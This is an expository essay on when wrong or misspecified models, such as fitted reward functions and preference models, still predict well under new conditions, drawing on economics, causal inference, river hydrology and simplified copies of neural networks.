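This is good evidence that a wrong model can predict the results of interventions, which Steinhardt saw no reason to expect. But the agreement was qualitative, and only the PI3K experiment was new. That experiment was a fairly weak test, since the model predicted little change. Removing the relevant loop from the model made its fit only slightly worse. Each intervention disabled a protein already in the model, so the researchers could represent the intervention directly. Lucas's economists could not do this with people's expectations, which their models left out. White and colleagues later found that the cell model could not fit a more varied set of simulated experiments.

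The success also came from the model as a whole rather than from its individual parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that if biologists measured the cell model's rates one by one instead of fitting them together, the measurements would have to be extremely precise and complete, and a single uncertain rate could often ruin the predictions. Fitting the rates together works better because an error in one can compensate for an error in another.

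Transtrum and his colleagues later reduced the model from 48 parameters to 12 without losing its fit to the data or its predictions. One of the 12 is the product of four of the original rates divided by the product of three others. This effective parameter doesn't correspond to any single reaction in the cell.

If models of preferences are sloppy too, the weights in a fitted reward function may together predict choices well but individually be poor measures of how much someone values, for example, their health. The function would then be good enough for a shop to forecast sales, but not for reusing the health weight in another model.

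### People as if they were rational

Economists defended wrong models of people long before anyone studied sloppiness. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples was an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if they had solved the equations of motion for the balls. Nobody thinks players do this, but the equations predict their shots well, because someone who regularly missed would not be an expert. Similarly, he thought firms behave as if they were maximising profit, because those that fall too far short go out of business.

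Friedman's first example was also gravity. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, and he thought a theory should specify the circumstances in which it works. A physicist's blog post, *Friedman's effective field theory* (2016), compares this with how physicists think about effective theories. According to the post, the only correction Friedman's account needs before it can be used in a physics class is to add that g is constant near the Earth's surface.

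Friedman's argument also suggests where "as if" models will fail. If someone secretly tilted the billiard table by two degrees, the equations would predict that the expert adjusts and keeps making the shots, but a real player would miss until they had practised on the tilted table. The model works where practice or competition has had time to bring behaviour close to the ideal, so it can fail when conditions change suddenly.

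The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related case for beliefs and desires. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want given its situation, then assumes it will act accordingly. For example, if a man phones home to say he is bringing his boss to dinner, and his wife asks him to buy wine, anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Predicting this from the physics of their bodies would take an enormous amount of calculation.

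In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that this success makes beliefs and desires real in much the same way as centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but it summarises something true about how the object moves. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail, even if that description contains some errors.

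This is a good answer to the objection that preferences can't be real because no model of them is exactly right, but it does not single out one set of preferences. Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which was correct. His test can also favour the wrong pattern. In the example of the 99 days of dull work, the model with the wrong reward had the lower total loss, so it gives a shorter description of what the person did.

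### Correcting the model as it fails

The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a more practical point in a note introducing Steinhardt's essay. Researchers could help a machine learn what people want by giving it a model of human biases. The model would probably be incomplete and inaccurate, but Shah expected it to do better than assuming that people act optimally, and thought researchers could improve it as they noticed failures. On this view, the alternative to an imperfect model is usually a worse one, because a machine can't infer what people want from their behaviour without assuming something about how they behave.

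The case of Alice, the procrastinator, supports this, since only the model that assumed she acted optimally assigned a high probability to her not caring about her task. But including a bias in the model doesn't guarantee an improvement. If Alice really didn't care, a model that assumed she was procrastinating would be wrong, and the simpler model would be right. A model that allows for a bias without assuming that everyone has it is safer.

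The plan to fix failures also depends on someone noticing them. This is reasonable for a machine that recommends drinks, because customers will stop buying the ones they dislike. It is less reassuring if the first visible failure does serious harm, or if the model keeps predicting people's choices correctly while misrepresenting their reasons.

### The missing small ratio

The main objection to the gravity argument is that the error from treating gravity as constant depends on a known small ratio, and nobody has found such a ratio for human preferences. A person using 9.8 m/s² knows that the error grows with height, how high they can go before it matters, and roughly how large it will be. Someone using a fitted reward function usually knows none of these things about its error.

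In the model of drinks, a somewhat warmer summer tripled the fitted preference for cold drinks, and nothing in the model indicated that it would. By comparison, climbing to the cruising altitude of an airliner changes g by 0.3%.

The physicists who study sloppy models recognise this problem in other fields. Machta and colleagues traced the simplicity of their hopping model to the ratio between two scales, and noted that many sciences lack such a clear distinction. Transtrum and colleagues wrote that in economics and systems biology, every model has to neglect some behaviour without a small parameter to justify it. White and colleagues added that sloppy models rarely have a clear gap between the parameter combinations that matter and those that don't. A detail just too small to notice in the old data may therefore matter in new conditions.

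People also remember what has happened to them and respond to it. A shopper who has been misled by a discount, for example, may ignore the next one. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) argues that effective theories of systems with memory need extra terms for feedback and for the order of events, and treats minds and societies as a more complex class of system for this reason.

Fitted preferences may still predict behaviour outside their data. The cell model had no obvious small ratio either, and it predicted new experiments. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) argues that sloppiness can justify simple theories without a small ratio, but it also warns that complex models fitted to data can make correct predictions without being guaranteed to. Without a small ratio, people usually learn how far to trust a model by testing it under new conditions,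 which is little help to someone who needs to know beforehand. Some researchers hope to find a substitute, for example in "natural latents", which are summary quantities that observers could work out from many different parts of a system.

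## The view that it depends on what stays constant

Economists in the 1940s and 1950s developed the view that a fitted value summarises a relation that holds only because certain other things stay constant. The value will still hold after any change that leaves those things alone, but may fail after any other. This view covers both a line fitted to part of a parabola, which fails a short distance away, and the figure of 9.8 m/s² for gravitational acceleration, which works almost everywhere people live.

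### Autonomy

The economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea in 1944 with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. This relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it depends on every working part of the car, so it can break down as soon as one of them changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has very little autonomy. He called the laws of friction and thermodynamics highly autonomous, because they describe how some parts of the car work regardless of what happens to the others.

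Autonomy is a matter of degree and is relative to a set of possible changes. Haavelmo imagined listing every structure the economy might plausibly have. The more of these structures a relation holds in, the more autonomous it is.

He also separated two ways in which a factor can matter. Its potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, and its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular set of data it accounts for. A model can safely leave out a factor with little potential influence. If it leaves out a factor with a large potential influence that happens to stay constant, it works only until that factor changes. The constant 9.8 m/s² leaves out one factor of each type. Latitude never changes gravity by much, while height can change it enormously but hardly varies for people on the ground.

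In the invented drinks example, if all the data come from warm days, temperature has no factual influence and a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. But the same model predicts that customers will choose the cold drink 90% of the time on cool days too, when they actually choose it 30% of the time. Haavelmo thought economists were prone to this mistake because their data often looked simpler than their theories, which led them to drop parts of the theory that seemed unnecessary but might have explained a later break in the data.

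A relation can predict successfully for a long time without being autonomous, if nothing happens to disturb it. Haavelmo did not think logic or mathematics could settle which relations were autonomous, since different sets of equations can describe the existing data equally well. To identify the autonomous ones, researchers have to know something about how the system works.

### Knowing only what the change disturbs

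Someone planning one particular change does not need a model that stays accurate under every change. In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Heckman (2010) calls this Marschak's Maxim, after Jacob Marschak, who made the point in 1953. To answer many policy questions, a researcher needs only some combination of the model's parameters that the policy leaves unchanged, and that combination is often much easier to estimate than the individual parameters.

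For example, suppose a drinks stall with no competitors pays $2 for each drink and sells 100 − 10p drinks a day at a price of p dollars. If the government taxes each drink by t dollars, the most profitable price is 6 + t/2 dollars, and the stall sells 40 − 5t drinks a day. An economist who has seen sales under two tax rates can fit a line to them and predict sales under a third, without knowing anything about the stall's costs or customers.

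But the same line would also describe a stall that pays $4 for each drink and sells 120 − 10p. If the government drops the tax and caps the price at $5, this stall will sell 70 drinks and the stall with lower costs will sell 50. Because the economist's line fits both stalls, its two numbers, 40 and 5, are reliable for predicting the effect of a new tax but not of a price cap, even though the data and the fit are the same in both cases.

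This answers the sceptics' claim that fitted values mean nothing outside their data, but only if someone can tell in advance what a change will disturb. If a competitor opens on the day the tax rises, the line's predictions will fail. Economists have found it hard to identify relations that hold under many policies. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, calls a relation "policy invariant" if a policy can change the variables in it without changing the relation, and concedes that economic data have yielded few stable parameters of this sort. Marschak's approach requires less, since a relation has to hold only under the policy in question.

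### Judging a value by many conditions

Steinhardt proposed a similar remedy for misspecified models. A wrong model has no true parameter value, so he would call a value good if it predicts well under many counterfactual distributions, meaning the data that would arise in circumstances that could occur but have not. By this standard, 9.8 m/s² is a good value for gravitational acceleration near the ground, but no slope is good for a line fitted to the parabola over a wide range of inputs.

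The standard also applies to latent variables. If some feature of a person's utility function would lead them to act differently in at least one of the circumstances considered, a model that is wrong about that feature will make a wrong prediction somewhere. For example, a model that wrongly represents someone as enjoying dull work would fail if the circumstances included a shortcut to the goal.

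Steinhardt admits that his proposal is more a goal than a method. Researchers usually cannot observe the counterfactual distributions, so it is unclear how they would train a model to predict them. A reader at Johns Hopkins University doubted that counterfactuals avoid the problem of misspecification, since anyone predicting them must still worry about whether the model is right.

The choice of circumstances matters too. The same reader pointed out that siblings' eye colours are reliably correlated because siblings share parents, although neither sibling's eye colour causes the other's. A model that predicts one sibling's eye colour from the other's could do well in many populations, but it would fail if one of the siblings put on coloured contact lenses. Steinhardt would handle this by including that intervention among the test conditions, which requires someone to think of it beforehand.

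### Searching for relations that stay the same

Sometimes researchers do have data from several conditions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method that uses such data to look for causes. They start from the idea that if a set of variables consists of all the direct causes of an outcome and nothing else, the relation between those variables and the outcome should stay the same when other things change. In the linear version, they assume that some set S of the recorded variables satisfies

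y = μ + γ·x_S + noise

with the same μ, γ and distribution of noise in every condition, or "environment", and with noise that is independent of the variables in S. The method then has three steps:

1. Fit y using every possible set of recorded variables, including the empty set.
2. Reject a set if its coefficients or the size of its errors differ between environments by more than chance would explain.
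3. Report only the variables that belong to every surviving set.

For example, suppose a shop records the temperature, its sales of cold drinks and the number of empty bottles in its recycling bin. Warm weather increases sales, and sales increase the number of bottles. If each variable is measured in suitable units as a difference from its average, sales equal temperature plus noise with a variance of 1, and bottles equal sales plus separate noise with a variance of 1. The variance of temperature is 1 in spring and 4 in summer.

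| Variables used to predict sales | Spring: coefficients | Spring: error variance | Summer: coefficients | Summer: error variance | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 5 | No |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Bottles | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | No |
| Temperature and bottles | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Temperature is the only variable in both surviving sets, so the method correctly reports it as a cause of sales and leaves out bottles.

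Using both variables gives the best fit and halves the error variance. But suppose passers-by start throwing their own bottles in the bin, and the variance of the noise in the bottle count rises from 1 to 7. The model with both variables, fitted before this change, now has an error variance of 2, while the model with only temperature still has an error variance of 1. The coefficients on temperature and bottles still predicted well after the weather changed, but not after people began using the bin differently.

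If the test wrongly rejects a constant relation at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable the method reports is a real cause. This is because the true set of causes then passes the test at least 95% of the time, and the method reports only variables that belong to every set that passes. Whenever the true set passes, every reported variable must therefore belong to it.

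Peters and his co-authors tried the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They predicted which genes affected which others, then checked the predictions against deletions they had held back. Six of the eight predictions they could check were correct, whereas random guesses were right about 9% of the time. None of the four other methods they tested got more than two of its top eight right.

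Eight predictions are not many, but they are encouraging evidence for the conditional view, because the researchers thought their linear model was probably wrong. To guard against its errors, they made a prediction for a gene only if at least one set of variables fitted it reasonably well. When they relaxed that requirement, only nine of 21 predictions were correct.

### Where invariant prediction stops working

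With data from only one environment, the empty set always counts as constant, so the method reports no causes. It may also report few causes when the environments are similar. Peters and colleagues applied it to 4,739 US school pupils, whom they divided by how far they lived from a college, to find out what affected their chances of getting a degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the test for constancy. Only two variables, test scores and whether the father had a degree, had effects clearly distinguishable from zero. The number of sets doubles with every extra variable, so in large problems researchers have to limit the search.

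The basic method assumes that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. Peters and his co-authors describe a version that allows for hidden variables, but it is much harder to compute. They also assume that the outcome's own mechanism stays the same in all environments, or all but a few. This is a serious restriction for models of preferences. If a person's tastes change between environments, the relation between their circumstances and their choices changes too, and the method may find no constant relation.

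If the model has the wrong form, the method can miss real causes. Lines fitted to two ranges of the parabola have different slopes, so the method rejects x even though x is the only cause of y. The researcher at least learns that the slope is not constant. A wrong model can also lead the method to report variables that are not direct causes. Peters and his co-authors show that, under some further assumptions, every variable it reports is still a direct or indirect cause.

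### What an agent must know to cope with change

Invariant prediction shows that knowledge of causes can help someone predict under new conditions, but it leaves open whether they could do so without that knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have this knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of changes.

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision, and its payoff depends on both the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best possible decision. Shifts alter variables in the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, either always or with a certain probability. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot practise under the new conditions.

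They proved that if the agent decides optimally under all such shifts, an observer who knows the payoffs can work out from its decisions alone which variables causally affect which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that influences the payoff. The result holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are those whose probabilities happen to have very particular values.

The proof finds the point at which a shift changes the agent's decision. For example, suppose a doctor has to guess whether a patient has a fever, and knows only that some share of the patients have taken a drug that always removes fevers. The doctor guesses "fever" when this share is below 37.5%, and "no fever" when it is above. At the switch, the chance of a fever must be 50%. If p is the chance of a fever without the drug, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.8. An observer could repeat this with patients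 whose infections had been cured to learn how fever depends on infection.

If an agent is only nearly optimal, the observer can infer the probabilities less exactly. If the doctor's guesses can be up to five percentage points less accurate than the best ones, the switch could come slightly early or late, and the observer could infer any value of p between about 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt proved that the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The observer may also miss weak causal links. Conversely, they showed that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low under these shifts.

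### What the theorem implies for wrong models

The theorem supports the sceptics in one respect. If an agent relies on a model that is badly wrong about the causes of its payoff, some shift will make it choose badly, no matter how much the model is fitted.

But a shift that would make the model fail may never happen. The theorem requires the agent to cope with shifts in every variable in the environment, and few people need a model that can do that. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned only some of the causal relations. A model can also be wrong about anything that does not affect the payoff. This fits the view that a wrong model can be good enough for some shifts and not for others.

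The theorem also explains why a perfect fit may not be enough to predict behaviour outside the training data. Suppose a disease causes a symptom. A model in which the symptom causes the disease can fit data on how often the two occur together equally well, but it wrongly implies that removing the symptom will cure the patient. An agent that has learned the exact frequencies still cannot know how to respond to a treatment unless it has other data or makes further assumptions.

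The theorem has more limited implications for inferring preferences. Its observer knows what the agent wants and infers what the agent knows about the world, whereas the observer in inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the agent wants. The theorem also excludes cases where the agent's decision changes the part of the environment that determines its payoff, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also shows that an agent that only needs to do well at the next step does not have to learn how likely each situation is to follow from its actions.

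### Natural latents

A latent variable that works well in one model might have no counterpart in another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a counterpart is guaranteed. Suppose a physicist and a chemist model the same container of gas. Their models give the same probabilities for everything they measure, but may use different latent variables to explain it. The physicist wants to be certain that the chemist's latent variables, whatever they are, contain the same information as hers.

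Wentworth and Lorell's answer uses two properties:

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the latent variable, no part of the system gives any further information about the other parts.
- **Redundancy:** any single part is enough to work out the latent variable.

They call a variable with both properties a natural latent, and their standard example is temperature. If a gas has settled to a uniform temperature, a physicist can work out that temperature from any reasonably large part of the gas. Once she knows it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one part gives her no further information about the motion in a distant part.

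Wentworth and Lorell proved that a natural latent is a function of any other latent variable that mediates between the same parts. A mediating variable accounts for everything the parts share. Each part separately determines the natural latent, so the parts share the information about it, and the mediating variable must contain that information. The physicist can therefore find the temperature in the chemist's model, provided that the chemist's latent variable also accounts for everything the parts share.

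They also proved that no weaker condition gives this certainty. The chemist could use the exact state of one part of the gas as the latent variable, since once that state is known, the part gives no further information about the rest. The physicist's variable is then a function of the chemist's only if that part alone determines it. The chemist could have chosen any part, so each part alone must determine the physicist's variable, which is the redundancy condition.

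The conditions need not hold exactly. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches disagree only about 2% of the time. The more common side is therefore almost redundant, and someone who knows the bias can nearly always tell which side that is.

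Many systems have no useful natural latent, and a fitted preference often fails the test for one. In the drinks example, suppose that each week's sales are one part of the system, and that the weather stays the same within a week but varies between weeks. Utilities fitted to warm weeks differ greatly from those fitted to cool weeks, and no single week's sales are enough to estimate the overall preference, so it is not redundant. If neighbouring weeks tend to have similar weather, the overall preference does not mediate between weeks either, because one week's sales help to predict the next week's even when the overall preference is already known.

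A preference that passed the test would be more trustworthy in that it would not be an accident of one researcher's choice of model. This answers part of Steinhardt's worry about calling a fitted variable "utility". Redundancy might also help if a change affected only one part of the system, since observers could still infer the latent variable from the other parts.

But the theorem does not show that the variable will predict anything under new conditions. It assumes that both models already agree about the observations, and this agreement may be limited to the conditions under which the researchers collected their data. If someone heats one side of the container, for example, its parts no longer share a temperature. A physicist and a chemist who had both assumed a uniform temperature could translate perfectly between their models and still make the same wrong prediction.

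## Whether the fitted value moves when the conditions change

People can measure how far a wrong model's best-fit value moves when they refit the model under new conditions, and much of the disagreement over wrong models depends on this distance. Statisticians have worked it out for covariate shift, where only the inputs change. Hydrologists have tested it in river models, using records that cover both wet and dry decades. Machine-learning researchers have run similar tests on simplified copies of neural networks.

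### When the model is right

The best-fit value of a well-specified model does not move under covariate shift, because the same parameter setting is right for every input. But some inputs reveal that setting more precisely than others. Ge and colleagues, who proved that ordinary maximum likelihood is about as good as any method in this case, also calculated its error. On the new inputs, its expected loss exceeds that of the true parameters by an amount of order

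Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

where n is the number of training observations. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. I_S measures this for the training inputs (S for "source") and I_T for the new ones (T for "target"). If I_S is large, the training data determine the parameters precisely, so its inverse I_S⁻¹ describes how uncertain the estimates are. Multiplying by I_T weights each uncertainty by how much it matters for the new inputs. Tr, the trace, then adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix to give a single number.

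For example, suppose y equals βx plus noise with variance 1, and the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the new inputs have the same distribution, the trace is 1. If their mean moves to 3, the trace is 3² + 1 = 10, so a researcher needs ten times as much data for the same accuracy. More data from the original distribution can still make up for the shift, which was not true of the line fitted to the parabola.

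Ge and colleagues think the well-specified case is increasingly relevant, because large modern models can represent almost any relationship. But their theorem also requires the training data to determine every parameter. Data with x between 0 and 1 cannot determine a parameter that only affects the curve above x = 1, so I_S has no inverse and the theorem does not apply. Making a model flexible enough to represent the true relationship may therefore remove the guarantee that it will predict well outside its training data.

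### When the model is wrong

Ordinary maximum likelihood has no such guarantee when the model is misspecified. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied a remedy, which is to give each training observation the weight

δ(x) = (density of x among the new inputs) / (density of x among the training inputs).

Observations typical of the new conditions then count for more. Shimodaira proved that, with enough data, these weights are optimal if the model is misspecified, whereas equal weights are optimal if it is well-specified.

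Reweighting can greatly reduce the error of the line fitted to y = x² on [0, 1]. Suppose the new inputs will fall evenly between 0.5 and 1. The weight δ is then 2 in the upper half of the data and 0 in the lower half, so reweighting discards the lower half. The slope rises from 1 to 1.5, and the mean squared error on the new inputs falls from 1/180 to 1/2880, a factor of 16.

Reweighting throws away half the data, so if the data are noisy, the reweighted line varies more from sample to sample than the ordinary line, though it has less systematic error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a rough calculation suggests that the ordinary line predicts better with fewer than about 100 observations. Shimodaira reached a similar conclusion for samples of moderate size, where the best weights lie between equal weights and the full density ratio.

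Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, studied these intermediate weights. They raise δ to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the shift and 1 corrects for it fully. If the model is wrong, the best-fit value can change with λ, whereas it stays the same if the model is right. Suppose the new inputs still lie between 0 and 1 but their density is proportional to x, so high values are more common. The slope of the line fitted to the parabola is then 1 when λ is 0, 1.11 when λ is 0.5 and 1.2 when λ is 1. An analyst can therefore check whether the coefficients change with the weights by more than chance would explain. If they do, the model is misspecified in a way that matters for the new inputs.

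Zhang and colleagues' own method averages the fits for many values of λ. It weights each fit using a sample of the new inputs, without their outputs. They proved that if the model is wrong, the average eventually predicts about as well as the best mixture of those fits. If the model is right, a version with a penalty that grows with the sample size puts nearly all its weight on fits close to the ordinary one. Users therefore don't have to know in advance whether their model is wrong.

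None of these methods helps where there are no training data. If the data lie between 0 and 1 and the new inputs between 2 and 3, the density ratio is undefined, and there are no observations in the new range to weight more heavily. A line through the parabola at x = a and x = b predicts 9 − (3 − a)(3 − b) at x = 3, which is at most 5 if a and b are no greater than 1. Every weighted fit is an average of such lines, so no reweighting, even one chosen with full knowledge of the parabola, can raise the prediction above 5, although the true value is 9.

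It is also a problem if the training data barely cover the new conditions. If the new inputs fall between 0.99 and 1, reweighting uses only one observation in 100. Ge and colleagues needed an upper limit on the density ratio to prove that reweighting works, and they proved it optimal only in specially constructed cases. Reweighting can therefore correct a wrong model only for conditions that the training data already include.

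### Rivers in wetter and drier decades

A rainfall–runoff model predicts a river's flow from the weather in its catchment, the land that drains into it. The simpler models treat the catchment as a few connected tanks that fill with rain, leak and lose water to evaporation. Real catchments are much more complicated, so the fitted tank sizes and leak rates are effective parameters. Hydrologists calibrate the model by fitting these parameters to past flows, and often use the fitted model to predict flows in a future climate.

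Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, tested how well such parameters transfer, using three models and daily records from 216 catchments in south-east Australia, mostly covering 1974 to 2006. They calibrated each model on every ten-year period, then tested it without refitting on every ten-year period that did not overlap with the calibration period. This gave an average of 125 tests per catchment for each model. Many periods shared years, so the tests were not independent, but they covered a wide range of changes in climate.

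Their error measure combined the typical error in daily flow (calculated on the square roots of the flows, so that floods did not dominate) with the error in total flow. They compared the error of the transferred parameters with the smallest error the same model could achieve on the test period, which they found by calibrating it directly on that period. This comparison largely separates the effect of moving the parameters from the model's other faults. A result of 20% means that the error was a fifth larger with the old parameters than with the best ones.

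| Model | Fitted parameters | Typical increase in error, similar rainfall | Typical increase in error, calibration period 15% wetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 4 | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 7 | 20% | 30% |

The best-fit values depended on the climate but remained somewhat useful after it changed. For two of the three models, more than half of the extra error occurred even when rainfall was similar. Part of that error probably came from differences that don't appear in the averages, such as how the rain fell from day to day. Moving parameters from wet periods to dry ones caused more error than moving them the other way. Changes in temperature had no comparable effect, probably because the flow of these rivers depends mainly on the amount of rain.

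The errors also had a consistent direction. Models calibrated in wetter decades overestimated the flow in drier ones, and models calibrated in drier decades underestimated the flow in wetter ones. When average rainfall differed by 10–20%, and potential evaporation (what would evaporate if water were unlimited) by 1–2%, estimates of total flow were typically wrong by about 20%. This error is serious for water supply planning, because planners would expect too much water as the climate became drier.

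*Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2016) reports that Vaze and colleagues had earlier tested four models in 61 catchments in the same region to find out how much conditions can change before such models predict poorly. The predictions were generally acceptable if rainfall was no more than 15% lower or 20% higher than in the calibration period. A hydrologist can use these limits much as an engineer uses the height limit for 9.8 m/s². But the limits came from tests on particular rivers, and no theory explains how they should change for other rivers.

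Coron and colleagues describe two catchments that had experienced similar changes in climate. On the Rose River, parameters fitted to wet and dry periods gave nearly the same predictions. On Pranjip Creek, the predictions varied greatly and followed the rainfall of the calibration period almost exactly. The researchers could not find a characteristic that reliably separated the two kinds of catchment, although the largest errors tended to occur where little of the rain reached the river.

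### Why the river models failed

Covariate shift may not explain all of these failures. Hughes and Vaze (2015), in *Non-stationarity driven by long-term change in catchment storage*, report that the relation between rainfall and runoff in south-western Australia changed over 40 years as rainfall declined. This suggests that the way the land turns rain into river flow changed. If the cause was a fall in underground water storage, this would be a change of mechanism only relative to a model that leaves out that storage.

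Fowler and colleagues suspected that hydrologists were often blaming the models for a fault in the calibration. A calibration picks the parameters that fit one period best, but other parameters may fit that period almost as well and a drier period much better. They tested five models in 86 Australian catchments, searching for the parameters that gave the best compromises between fitting a dry period and fitting the other years. By the more lenient of their two standards, the usual test found 282 failures in 430 cases. In 155 of these failures, the same model performed acceptably in both periods with different parameters. By the stricter standard, this was true of 120 of the 347 failures.

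So the best-fit value often moved when it didn't have to. The equations were good enough for both climates, but fitting them to one climate gave parameters that worked only there. This is encouraging for wrong models in general, but less so for someone with data only from wet years. Fowler and colleagues found the better parameters by looking at the dry years too. Without those years, they couldn't have told these parameters apart from the many others that also fitted slightly less well than the best fit.

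Some hydrologists recommend a remedy much like reweighting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *The transferability of hydrological models under nonstationary climatic conditions*, tested two models on 30 Australian catchments with at least 60 years of daily records. They concluded that hydrologists should calibrate on dry years to predict a dry future, and on wet years to predict a wet one. As with the line and the parabola, this works only if the record contains years as dry or as wet as those to come.

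### Neural networks in a changed climate

Hydrologists now often use neural networks instead of models made of tanks. The most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), learns the relation between weather and flow from data and can retain information about conditions many steps earlier. It is flexible enough to avoid many of the errors built into a simpler model, but its standard form does not enforce physical laws such as the conservation of water.

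Clark, Lerat and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for monthly rainfall–runoff modelling*, compared LSTMs, which are flexible models, with a conventional model called WAPABA in 496 Australian catchments. They fitted both to monthly data up to 1995, minimising the average error in the square root of the flow, and tested them on later years, which included the long Millennium Drought. The LSTM did at least as well as WAPABA in 69% of catchments and handled the new conditions better.

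Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, found a different pattern in 918 catchments in and around the Alps. They trained their models on data from 1960–1990 and tested them on the warmer period 2000–2023. They mainly measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the river's average flow. The LSTM had a median score of 0.74–0.79, compared with 0.53–0.56 for HBV, a conventional model. But the LSTM's score fell by 0.04–0.05 in the warmer period, while HBV's fell by only 0.02–0.03. A hybrid of the two scored 0.68–0.71 and lost at most 0.03.

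These losses are small, and the LSTM was still the most accurate model after the climate had warmed. But it was worse than the other two at predicting how much the rivers would change. Observed average flows fell by 4.6–9.4% between the two periods, whereas the LSTM predicted falls of 8.5–12.6%. The hybrid and HBV agreed well with the observed changes. The LSTM is therefore the better choice for predicting next year's flow, but there is reason to prefer one of the others for predicting the effect of further warming. All three models did worse in catchments where snow matters most, which suggests that none of them represents melting well enough.

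The two studies may disagree because one tested drought in Australia and the other warming in Europe, and because they used different conventional models. Behfar, Booij and Nourani likewise found that two conventional models did better than two machine-learning models when the test climate differed from the training climate.

The type of network also matters. *EvoBench* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for environmental models, trained several networks on river data from 1986–2010 and tested them on 2011–2022. A Transformer, the type of network used in most language models, had the largest gap between dry and wet years, with Nash–Sutcliffe scores of 0.41 in dry years and 0.55 in wet years. All the networks also badly underestimated floods. On the days with the highest 1% of flows, the LSTM's predictions were 34% too low, compared with 13% for the US government's National Water Model.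 The comparison may favour the government model, since its developers could have calibrated it on some of the test years.

Tests with invented weather can reveal errors that historical records would miss. *HydroTuring* (2026) describes an LSTM that passed five of 11 such tests. It correctly produced more runoff from a wetter catchment, and it settled to a steady flow under constant weather. But when the researchers added 120 mm of rain, its predicted daily flow later fell 0.18 mm below its prediction without the extra rain, which makes no physical sense. The model also responded slightly too weakly when warming increased the demand for evaporation. An LSTM can learn to predict river flow accurately in ordinary weather without learning how the river would respond to weather outside the training data.

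### Simplified copies of neural networks

With rivers, it is hard to tell whether the inputs or the mechanism changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a trained neural network as the system to predict, because its mechanism stays fixed and they can observe its response to any input. They often try to understand a large network by building a simpler version of it. The simpler version is useful for predicting the network's behaviour in new situations only if the two still agree there.

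Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small Transformers trained to predict which bracket should close next in a sequence. The training data had 200,000 sequences, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To make the prediction, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does so with attention, which compares lists of numbers representing the positions in the sequence and picks out the relevant positions.

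The researchers simplified these lists either by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most or by replacing each list with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. They chose the directions and the typical lists using a sample of the training data. They then measured how often the original and simplified networks made the same prediction on 20,000 sequences for each type of test.

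On bracket patterns that had appeared in training, the simplified network agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time, even when it kept only four directions. On new patterns, the two often disagreed, though the original was still almost always right. The simplified network also failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly, so someone relying on it would have underestimated what the original could do.

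This seems to be because the simplification kept whatever varied most in the training data, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. Finer distinctions varied less and were rarely needed for the training data, but the network relied on them for new patterns. In Haavelmo's terms, they had little factual influence but a large potential influence. Friedman and colleagues thought including the new kinds of sequence when choosing the simplification might close some of the gap. But the simplification could still drop a feature that varies little, even if the network needs it.

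They also tried a simplification that did not depend on the training data, in which the network attended only to the bracket with the highest score instead of spreading its attention over several. It agreed closely with the original network on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original. Removing the dependence on the training data helped with one kind of new input but did not make the simplification reliable for every kind.

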